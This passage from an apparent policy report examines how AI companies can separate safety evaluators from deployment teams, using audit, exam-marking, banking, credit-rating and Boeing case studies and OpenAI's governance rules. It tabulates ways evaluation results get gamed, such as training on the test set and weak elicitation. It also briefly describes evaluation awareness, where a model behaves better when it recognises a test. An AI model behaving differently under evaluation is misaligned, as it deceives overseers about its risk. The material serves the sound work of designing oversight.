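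For AI companies, this supports giving one group the job of finding reasons against release while the deployment team argues for it. Competing advocates may also protect a decision maker who takes reports at face value. According to Beniers and colleagues, Milgrom and Roberts found that such a person is more likely to receive the relevant information when several parties with conflicting interests supply it. A board of directors without technical expertise may be in this position.

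The result relies on the strong assumptions that the advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence, that the decision maker can judge what they bring, and that everyone works only for money. A team that earns its reward when the company tightens restrictions has a reason to exaggerate flaws, just as the deployment team has a reason to minimise them. Many safety researchers would also look for evidence on both sides for a fixed salary because they want to know the answer, and hiring one of them as a neutral investigator would cost much less than $60,000.

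Beniers and colleagues add that advocates may work better in turn than at the same time. If one side finds evidence early, the other can at best bring the decision back to the status quo, and will stop searching unless the company rewards that outcome too. But advocates may then collect the reward without searching. When they search in turn, the company can adjust the second advocate's reward to what the first one found. Many European governments prepare budgets this way, with spending ministries asking for money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. An AI company could ask the deployment team to submit its case for release and then give the evaluators time to challenge it. This would add a delay just before the launch, or make the search less thorough if time is short.

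In *The Organization of Delegated Expertise*, Gromb and Martimort study experts with no assigned side and argue that a decision maker should reward an expert when the facts or other experts confirm their recommendation. In AI safety, the facts may arrive too late to help, since a dangerous flaw can go unexploited for years. Rewarding agreement between experts may lead them to collude to avoid contradicting each other. For example, two evaluation firms that both want to look accurate might learn to give the same cautious answer.

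### The case for integration

The most serious argument against separation is that it can take away the knowledge evaluators need to use their independence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a poorly informed superior will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority.

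In their model, the superior learns the best choice independently with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. The superior makes the real decision in a fraction E of cases. In a further fraction (1 − E)e, the superior is uninformed and accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests overlap enough. If a separate evaluation team has a veto but can judge only 30% of releases on its own evidence, and the deployment team always knows its own system, the deployment team will effectively decide the other 70%, even though the evaluation team formally has a veto over them.

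Evaluators could refuse to approve anything they don't understand. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves proposals because the average one is worth accepting, but that may not be true when a hidden flaw could be catastrophic. A rule of "no evidence, no release" would return real authority to the evaluators, but it would also hold back safe models whenever the evaluators were short of time or staff.

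Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority downwards, including an overloaded superior, an urgent decision and a requirement that several superiors agree before they can intervene. The first two can easily arise in the days before an AI launch. They also note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve a document if they get involved only once it is finished. An evaluator who first sees a model a week before launch is in a similar position. Engineers can often change the training data cheaply while planning a training run, but afterwards they may have to choose between an expensive repeat and a filter that covers up the problem. This favours having evaluators work alongside the developers from the beginning.

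Separation may also make the deployment team less willing to talk. An engineer who suspects a flaw might mention it to a colleague but not to a separate team that can cancel the launch. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate may share less information when the superior has formal authority, because the superior might use it against them, typically when their objectives are far apart. When their objectives are close, formal authority may instead encourage communication. Beniers and colleagues cite a similar finding by Crawford and Sobel that people communicate better when their preferences are closer.

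Deployment teams might also stop feeling responsible for safety. The same model partly explains why. The subordinate's investigation matters only when the superior is uninformed, so its expected benefit to the subordinate is (1 − E)b per unit of success, where b is the value of getting their preferred choice. If evaluators improve and E rises from 0.3 to 0.6, this benefit falls from 0.7b to 0.4b. A deployment team that expects the evaluators to find everything important has less reason to search, so total searching may grow by less than the extra evaluation the company pays for. The three lines model still assigns the risks to the deployment team, but that assignment does not ensure that the team acts on it.

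Some support for integration comes from outside this theory. Schuett lists added friction among the limitations of internal audit, and notes that companies that split risk management across several teams without coordinating them can duplicate work and leave gaps. He also cites a study of information technology audits by Stoel and colleagues, who found that audit quality depends on the auditors' technical competence and on good relations with the people they audit. In AI, safety work and product work overlap. Delaney and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful. A company that kept its safety and product engineers apart might have been slower to discover this.

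Most of these arguments are about access, timing and conversation, while the arguments for separation are mainly about pay and authority. A company could therefore let evaluators attend design meetings from the first month while paying them no launch bonus and having them report to a manager outside the product division. But close contact has a drawback, because people who work together every day do each other favours. If daily contact raises the outside firm's p from 0.4 to 0.8 and its k from 0.1 to 0.4, its value in Suzuki's formula rises from 0.36 to 0.48. If k rises to 0.6 instead, its value falls to 0.32. The break-even point is k = 0.55, but no company knows its own k.

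### Ten routes for displacement

The table lists ten ways the distortion could move elsewhere, using the example of the hypothetical model that complies with 6% of harmful requests, when the limit is 5% on a test of 500. For each, at least one form of separation between evaluators and deployment teams would prevent it or make it much harder.

| Route | How it could happen | Separation that would close it |
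|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | The company compares three firms and hires the one that usually counts half-answers as refusals. | Staffing and pay: a third party chooses and pays the firm. |
| Scope | The company orders a test in English only, although the model complies more often in other languages. | Authority: the evaluators decide what to test. |
| Timing | The evaluators measure 4% in May, and engineers make the model more obliging before its release in June. | Access: the evaluators test the version that the company will release. |
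| Access | The evaluators test the model behind a safety filter, although some customers will use it without one. | Access: the evaluators can use every setting that customers can. |
| Elicitation effort | The evaluators type each request once, although a determined criminal would reword it 20 times. | Pay and access: the evaluators gain nothing from a quick pass and have time to search. |
| Threshold | An executive sees the 6% result and raises the limit to 7%. | Authority: someone outside the launch sets the limit in advance. |
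| Interpretation | The deployment team's summary describes 30 compliances as within the margin of error of the limit. | Reporting line and publication: the evaluators send their own conclusions to the board and may publish them. |
| Override | The chief executive accepts the 6% result and releases the model anyway. | Authority: a failed test blocks the release. |
| Training towards the test | Engineers train the model on the 500 requests until it refuses nearly all of them. | Test secrecy: the evaluators keep the requests from everyone who trains the model. |
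| The evaluator's own targets | The evaluators' manager rewards finished reports, so they skip the slow checks that would have found more compliances. | Pay: the evaluators' rewards depend on accuracy. |

Moving evaluators to a new manager would help most directly with interpretation. It might also make them search harder, but it would not give them a later version of the model or stop anyone from training on the test.

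Distortion can return by some of these routes without anyone making a false statement. With 30 compliances out of 500, the margin of error runs from about 4% to about 8%, so someone summarizing the result can correctly call it consistent with a 5% limit without mentioning that it is equally consistent with 8%.

The largest gap between reported and actual risk could come from elicitation effort, the work evaluators put into drawing out the worst a model will do. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of complying with a certain request under each new wording. A criminal who tries 20 wordings has a 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%, chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts are not fully independent and a model may refuse some requests however anyone words them. An evaluator who tries each request once will report 6%, which a reader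 may mistake for the chance that a criminal succeeds.

Independence from the deployment team can close the other routes, but it doesn't stop the evaluator's own targets from distorting its work. A completely separate organisation can still reward its staff for speed or for dramatic findings.

Whether displacement cancels the benefit of separation depends on what each remaining route costs the deployment team. Suppose it takes $20,000 worth of effort and favours to sway the people who score the answers, $35,000 to get an easier set of requests accepted and $60,000 to have the limit raised. A deployment team will use the cheapest route if the launch is worth more than that route costs. If the company protects the scoring, the cheapest remaining route costs $35,000. Teams that would gain $30,000 from the launch then stop distorting the result, but teams that would gain $100,000 seek an easier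 set of requests instead. To deter those teams as well, the company would have to raise the cost of every route above $100,000.

Giving evaluators a veto while the deployment team still chooses the test could produce more gaming than giving them an advisory role. If a failed test blocks the launch and executives can no longer waive it, passing becomes more valuable to the deployment team. The team will then use ways of passing that weren't worthwhile before, for the same reason that the manager in Kofman and Lawarree's model offers a larger bribe when the punishment is heavier.

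Some routes are also harder to see than others. Raising a limit or overriding a result leaves a record, but an evaluator can try one wording where 20 were needed without anyone having to sign off. A company that cannot close every route therefore has reason to start with the hidden ones, even if executives can still overrule results openly.

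## What happened when other fields separated the measurer from the measured?

Researchers have recorded what happened when people in several other fields changed who did the measuring. The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in India and school exams in New York, because researchers could compare the reported figures with a good estimate of the true ones. Banks and credit rating agencies provide weaker evidence, mostly about what happens when the measurer has a stake in the result. Boeing is a single case, which investigators reconstructed after two crashes.

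### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat is an industrial state in western India. In 1996, its High Court introduced a scheme that requires factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, the scheme has strong safeguards. Auditors need relevant degrees and must renew their certificates every two years. They can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for filing false reports.

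Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had achieved little. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. The new system had four parts:

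- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

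Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants that were still under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 93% of readings for suspended particles, a chimney pollutant, were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41% were. The auditors had also placed 73% of these readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading just under the limit passes without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings met the limit, compared with 56% of the colleges', which means the auditors failed to report about two in three violations to the regulator.

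Under the new system, this gap between auditors and back-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued. 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The result is less certain when each firm's readings are compared with back-checks, because far fewer readings are available, but the estimate is in the same direction.

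Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The experiment simultaneously changed three terms in the condition for reporting a flaw, r + qF > kD + s. It made favours harder to pass on (a lower k), discovery more likely (a higher q) and accuracy better paid (a higher r). The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it to the plant. Without random assignment, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Two observations give some evidence about the separate effects, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if they had recently had a back-check elsewhere.

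The fee also rose by almost 90%, to a level that covered the cost of taking the samples. An AI company that paid its evaluators from an independent fund but gave them too few days to test would therefore copy only part of this reform.

Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases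 where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

The distortion could have moved elsewhere, since a plant that feared an honest audit might not submit one. In each year, 30% of plants in the new system filed no report, compared with 26% in the first year and 36% in the second under the old system. Neither difference is statistically significant. The dirtiest plants under the old system appear to have already been avoiding audits this way, and the reform does not seem to have led more plants to do so. Plants also knew the date of the auditor's visit and could run their filters properly that day, but they did not know when the back-checkers would come, so some of the remaining five-point gap may be due to the plants and not the auditors. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers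 might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Exam marking in New York

The Regents Examinations are New York State's exit exams for secondary schools. Each subject is scored from 0 to 100, and in the 2000s pupils needed at least 55 or 65 in five core subjects to graduate, depending on the diploma and the year they started. Until 2012, teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, though not always the teacher who had taught the pupil.

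*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examines 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. If teachers mark fairly, the number of pupils at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next. But too few pupils scored just below the pass marks of 55 and 65, and too many scored at or just above them. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the rest of the scores to estimate how many pupils should have scored near the pass marks. They concluded that teachers had raised about 6% of all papers to a pass mark, including 44% of those that would otherwise have just missed it. Exams for the city's younger pupils also had important cut-offs, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no such jump.

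The marking rules made this easier. In maths and science, schools had to mark a paper a second time if it scored between 60 and 64, but not if it scored between 65 and 69. This raises the pass rate even if every marking is honest, as it would if an AI team retested only after a failure. But Dee and colleagues show that honest corrections cannot explain the pattern, because almost all the extra scores in maths and science were exactly on the pass mark. Honest corrections would have moved papers by varying amounts in both directions.

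New York ended the practice in two steps, which makes the effect of each easier to distinguish than in Gujarat. In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé based on statewide score data, and in May the state's Board of Regents banned schools from re-scoring papers. Between June 2010 and June 2011, the share of near misses that teachers pushed up to 65 fell from 62–73% to 13–17%, depending on the group of schools. The ban cost almost nothing and removed roughly four-fifths of the manipulation, even though the same teachers were still marking papers in the same schools. Press coverage may explain part of the drop, because teachers now knew that outsiders could see what they were doing.

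The second step moved the marking out of the schools. In June 2012, 164 of the 330 high schools in the study joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites. In the pilot schools the share fell from 17.2% to 0.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the other schools it fell only from 13.0% to 12.3%. Officials had not picked the pilot schools by any formula, and pupils' earlier results were similar in both groups. All the schools used central marking by June 2013, and the manipulation disappeared. Dee and colleagues caution that no school tried central marking without the ban on re-scoring, so nobody knows whether central marking alone would have been enough.

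It is unclear why teachers raised the scores. The city graded its high schools largely on Regents pass rates, but the resulting pressure does not seem to have been the main reason. Teachers had raised an even larger share of near misses, about 60%, before the state and city introduced their accountability systems. Teachers in schools under heavy pressure raised scores about as often as those in other schools. In a randomised trial that paid school staff a bonus if the school met targets that included pass rates, teachers in the bonus schools manipulated 41% of near misses, compared with 44% in the others. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of just failing. The practice also varied between small groups of teachers within a school, and persisted more where the same teachers stayed. In Chicago's elementary schools, however, Jacob and Levitt had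 found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

Removing launch bonuses may therefore not be enough for AI companies. An evaluator with no financial stake may still know the engineers who have worked on a model for a year, and give them the benefit of the doubt when the model gives a partial answer. Teachers from other schools who marked the papers at a central site had less reason to be lenient, because they were unlikely to know the pupils.

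Honest marking had mixed effects on pupils. A raised score increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, so some pupils did not graduate because of the reform. But a raised score reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, probably because pupils moved on without learning the basics. After the reform, many pupils who narrowly failed took the exam again, and some did much better.

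The study cannot rule out that the distortion moved elsewhere. Its method detects only an unnatural jump around a pass mark, so it would miss markers who were slightly generous to everyone and teachers who responded by drilling pupils more narrowly for the exam.

### Loan officers and bank risk managers

Banks have a similar problem to AI companies, because the employee who brings in a loan often also supplies the information used to judge its risk. One solution is to calculate the risk rating with a formula that uses only verifiable facts, such as the applicant's income. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications rated by such a formula. They found that loan officers whose pay depended on loan volume still manipulated the ratings significantly, and that the practice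 was widespread.

The officers could not change the formula, but they controlled its inputs. In a 2013 version of the study, Berg and colleagues found that officers increasingly used several trials to get a loan over the cut-off. The pattern appeared both when they compared loans on either side of the cut-off and when they looked at what happened after the cut-off changed. Loans that took more trials were also more likely to default, which we would not expect if most extra trials corrected honest mistakes, such as a mistyped salary.

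This is one of the clearest cases of displacement outside AI. The bank had removed the officer's judgement from the rating, and the manipulation moved to the inputs. The same could happen at an AI company that automates its safety tests if the deployment team still chooses the model version, the settings and the number of attempts. The bank study also suggests a simple remedy of logging every attempt, including the failures, because the number of trials contained information about a loan's risk that the final rating did not.

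Other evidence shows how much pay matters. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) analyses an experiment in which a company switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans and the loans were 15% larger, but default rates were 28% higher. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of divided effort. The experiment doesn't directly measure false reporting, because officers might have lent to riskier customers without misdescribing them.

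A bank can also improve reporting by rotating its loan officers, without changing anyone's pay. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a commercial bank that regularly moved its loan officers to new borrowers. The officers tended to withhold bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability, but when they expected to hand a borrower over to someone else, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Admitting to a problem loan does some damage to an officer's career, but less than having a successor discover it first. Rotation adds this check at little extra cost to the bank. An AI company could similarly give each new version of a model to a different evaluator, although the new evaluator would have to spend time learning the system.

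These studies concern individual employees. The most relevant evidence about whole departments comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. A bank's risk management function, like an internal AI evaluation team, belongs to the second line in the three lines model. Ellul and Yerramilli used hand-collected data on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised this function to build an index of its strength and independence. Banks with a high score before the 2008 financial crisis had lower extreme risk during it. The later, published version adds that these banks had fewer bad loans and better operating and stock performance in the crisis years. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score also had lower extreme risk and higher returns on assets.

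However, a cautious board may both hire a powerful chief risk officer and avoid dangerous investments, in which case the effect of the board's caution could be wrongly attributed to the risk function. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any difference between banks that stays constant, and allowed for the possibility that past losses lead a bank to strengthen its controls. These methods help, but they cannot fully exclude a change that affects both the risk function and the bank's investments, such as the arrival of a more careful chief executive. The index also combines strength with independence, so it cannot show whether a well-staffed department that reports to the head of trading does better than a weak one that reports to the board.

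Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. Selection complicates comparisons between banks with and without committees, because many large and complex banks had chosen to have one before the law required it. The finding is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's result, which concerned departments of full-time specialists rather than committees of directors. Stulz and colleagues also argue that a committee can be valuable without lowering risk, so we should not expect a bank with a good one to be safer. The same may be true of an AI company, where a board that understands its model's faults might reasonably release it anyway.

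### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay. They have their own management and staff, but under the client-pays model, the borrower pays for the rating. Before the 2008 crisis, the agencies rated large numbers of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices called tranches, the safest of which is repaid first. A top rating of AAA made a tranche easier to sell, so the issuer wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

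Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared a rating agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's model. The agency's staff often adjusted the model's result in the issuer's favour. In an earlier version of the study, Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA tranche was 12.1% larger than the model implied.

The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest adjustments from analysts, and the usual reasons for an adjustment did not explain them. Analysts may have good reasons to adjust a model's result, since they might know something the model leaves out. But if they had been adding useful knowledge, the CDOs with larger adjustments should have held up as well as the others, and those CDOs later suffered more severe downgrades. An AI evaluation firm whose staff can adjust an automated score before reporting it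 may face the same temptation, and should probably publish both the automated and adjusted scores.

An issuer could also approach several agencies and use the one that offered the best rating. Like private testing on Chatbot Arena, this practice, called ratings shopping, selects for luck even when every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent errors of the same typical size, the best of the three ratings will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average.

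But ratings shopping alone doesn't explain what happened with CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P with those rated by only one. Tranches with two ratings defaulted more often, though they should have defaulted less if the main problem was that issuers hid unfavourable ratings. The two agencies often disagreed considerably about the underlying risks but typically approved AAA tranches of the same size. Each adjusted its own model's result upward when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. A second opinion therefore adds little if both firms want the same client's business.

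Changing who pays seems to help, although the evidence is again a comparison and not an experiment. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. If the agencies had differed only in their methods, the amount of business should not have mattered.

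The agencies also provide some evidence about separation within an organisation. In another study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency. The first rated new CDOs and was close to the business side, while the second monitored them after issue. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The monitoring team worked later and may have had better information, so its independence might not explain the whole difference. Even so, the agency's top ratings did not reflect the judgements of people it already employed who had seen signs of the problem.

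### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new aircraft is safe enough to fly. At Boeing, authorised representatives, who are Boeing employees, carry out some of the certification tasks on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft and have excellent access to the engineers who designed it, but Boeing pays their salaries and wants the certificate.

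The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure then investigated how Boeing had developed the aircraft and how the FAA had certified it. Its preliminary findings (2020) listed "inherent conflicts of interest" among the authorised representatives as one of five main areas of concern. They also listed production pressure on Boeing's staff, information that Boeing had concealed from the FAA, customers and pilots, and faulty assumptions about critical technology, most notably about MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

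The final report also listed conflicted representation as a main factor, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). It blamed Boeing's engineers for their technical assumptions, its management for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", as quoted in the committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

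The case shows that good access does not protect an assessment when the assessors depend on the company. But it is weak evidence about how much their dependence mattered. The committee studied one aircraft with several problems, and had no similar aircraft with independent certifiers for comparison. Boeing could well have made the same assumptions about MCAS if its representatives had worked for the FAA, especially if managers had still withheld information from them. The report was also not bipartisan, since staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it.

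The FAA itself was much more separate from Boeing than the representatives were, and it failed too. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts, and Boeing's influence compromised its oversight. When the agency overruled its experts, the distortion was in the decision rather than the measurement. An AI regulator with skilled evaluators could make the same mistake if its managers can set aside the evaluators' findings without explaining why.

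### Which features went with success

Gujarat and New York had the clearest improvements. In both, those being assessed lost control over who assessed them. A factory could no longer choose its auditor, and a pupil's paper went to a stranger. The rating agencies were outside firms too, but their clients could switch to another agency. Whether an assessor is outside the company therefore seems to matter less than whether the company can choose or replace that assessor.

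It also helped when someone else could easily discover a false result. In Gujarat this was the back-checker, and in the bank with rotating staff it was the next loan officer. New York had no formal back-checks, but the false scores left a pattern so obvious that journalists found it in the state's own data. New York's ban on re-scoring also shows that if the main method of distorting results is already known, a simple rule can remove most of the distortion before anyone reorganises the staff.

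None of these reforms depended on finding more honest people. The same audit firms behaved differently under the two systems in Gujarat, and New York's central sites used ordinary teachers. This is encouraging for AI, where experienced evaluators are scarce and many have worked for the companies they would assess.

But AI companies release few models, which makes distortion hard to detect. Dee and colleagues could see the manipulation in New York because they had 1.6 million exam papers. Under Gujarat's reformed system, 39% of auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, when 14% should have been. If a company published six safety results a year and distorted them as much as those auditors did, two or three would typically be just under the limit. An honest company would have two or more there about one year in five, so a reader could not confidently tell the two companies apart.

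Random checks also deter less when there is little to check. If each visit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who makes 15 visits has a 96% chance of at least one. A company with two releases a year would have only a 36% chance under the same rule. Back-checks of AI releases would therefore need to cover a much larger share, and perhaps all the important ones.

AI safety also differs in having no settled true value to check against. In Gujarat, the auditor and back-checker measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, and the law set the limit. AI is easier to recheck in one respect, because an evaluator can run the same 500 requests on an exact copy of the model, while a factory's smoke has changed by the next visit. Repeating the requests would catch an evaluator who had miscounted or scored partial answers too leniently, but it would not show whether these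 were the right 500 requests or whether one wording of each was enough. An AI back-check therefore needs some fresh tests as well as an exact repeat, and people may disagree about what a difference between the results means.

The system under test can also adapt. Factories could do this to some extent by cleaning up before a scheduled visit, and unannounced back-checks countered this well because staff didn't know when to prepare. An AI model may be able to recognise a test from the wording of a request, even if nobody at the company knows a test is taking place. This is called evaluation awareness, and it could lead the model to behave better during the test than it does with ordinary users. Unannounced checks would not solve this problem, because the model could recognise them too.

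## How do AI companies separate the two inside the firm?

In Gujarat and New York, the people being assessed lost control over who assessed them. An AI company can't fully copy this with its own staff, because its evaluators and its deployment team ultimately report to the same boss, usually the chief executive. It can still decide how far up the company the two teams stay separate, who reads the test results first and who can stop a release. OpenAI's published rules cover most of these choices.

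### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the main rules and covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines two levels of danger for each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

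OpenAI staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers, and decide beforehand what score would suggest the model has reached a given level. To approximate what a skilled attacker could achieve, they test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. They treat even this result as a lower bound. As written, these rules address weak elicitation, one of the largest routes for displacement.

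The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The SAG decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical level, based on the scores and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do something dangerous. If the model has reached either level, the SAG reads a second report on the planned safeguards and the remaining risk. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or call for stronger ones.

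These rules let the SAG retest selectively, stopping when the automated scores are reassuring and asking for further evidence when they are worrying. If it usually did this, the effect would be like that of New York's one-sided rule for re-marking exam papers. OpenAI reduces this risk by also planning periodic deeper studies to check that the automated tests work. It has also sometimes erred toward caution, treating a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out.

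The SAG sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, who can accept or reject it or decide without the SAG's participation. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who often recommends delay could therefore lose the position after a year. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it would raise s in the condition for reporting a flaw, where s is what a person loses by making an unwelcome report.

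The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. It can review decisions and demand information, and the board has formal authority to reverse decisions. But Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a badly informed superior rarely uses such authority, and the committee gets much of its information from the leadership whose decisions it reviews.

Some features of OpenAI's process make it harder for leadership to hide from staff that it rejected a recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, possibly with redactions, but it does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation.

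An evaluator who disagrees with a decision can appeal under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The company prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, but they can also take them to its Compliance team, anonymously if they wish. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the SAG or the board committee. It may also conclude that the right people are already making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. But a report of misconduct, which includes deliberate violations of safety policies, goes to an investigator after a check for conflicts of interest. An evaluator who thinks leadership made an honest but dangerous mistake therefore has a weaker procedure than one who can allege that somebody broke the rules. The policy forbids retaliation and allows staff to report to outside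 authorities without telling OpenAI, but it does not delay a launch while Compliance considers a concern.

| Question | Answer at OpenAI | Main limit on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the tests? | OpenAI staff, who may also adopt tests from elsewhere. The SAG approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the tests rest. | The framework does not specify to whom these staff report or how the company pays them. |
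| Who runs them? | OpenAI staff. Outsiders may run additional tests. | OpenAI decides whether outside tests are warranted and feasible. |
| Who interprets the results? | The SAG, with the chair making any final decision for the group. | Leadership appoints the members and the chair. |
| Who decides on release? | The chief executive or a designated person. | The same person controls the resources for safety work. |
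| Who can override the decision? | The board. | The board depends heavily on leadership for information. |
| To whom can an evaluator appeal? | Compliance, which may involve leadership, the SAG or the board committee. Staff may also go to public authorities. | Compliance chooses whether to escalate, and does not conduct a formal investigation. |

OpenAI therefore separates advice from decision-making more clearly than it separates evaluators from the deployment team. Evaluators have a designated group, the SAG, to which they can report bad news, and the written record makes those reports harder to lose. But every internal step before the board depends on people whom the chief executive can appoint, replace or overrule.

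The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. This could allow displacement, because the company could respond to a bad result by relaxing the requirement. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders could then see that the requirement had changed and ask why.

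### How the rules worked for Astra

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It defines serious risk much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary a role in overseeing risk for EU purposes. The company's legal staff manage changes to the document, which the SAG and the head of preparedness, among others, may propose. Important changes go to the board committee and the Irish board for oversight, a weaker check than requiring their approval. OpenAI must publish these changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. The document does not change the decision path, and OpenAI (2026) said at its publication that the Preparedness Framework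 remained the foundation of its approach.

A hard case soon tested that path. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert advice. OpenAI paused its internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August the pause was still in force, and OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) was also on hold.

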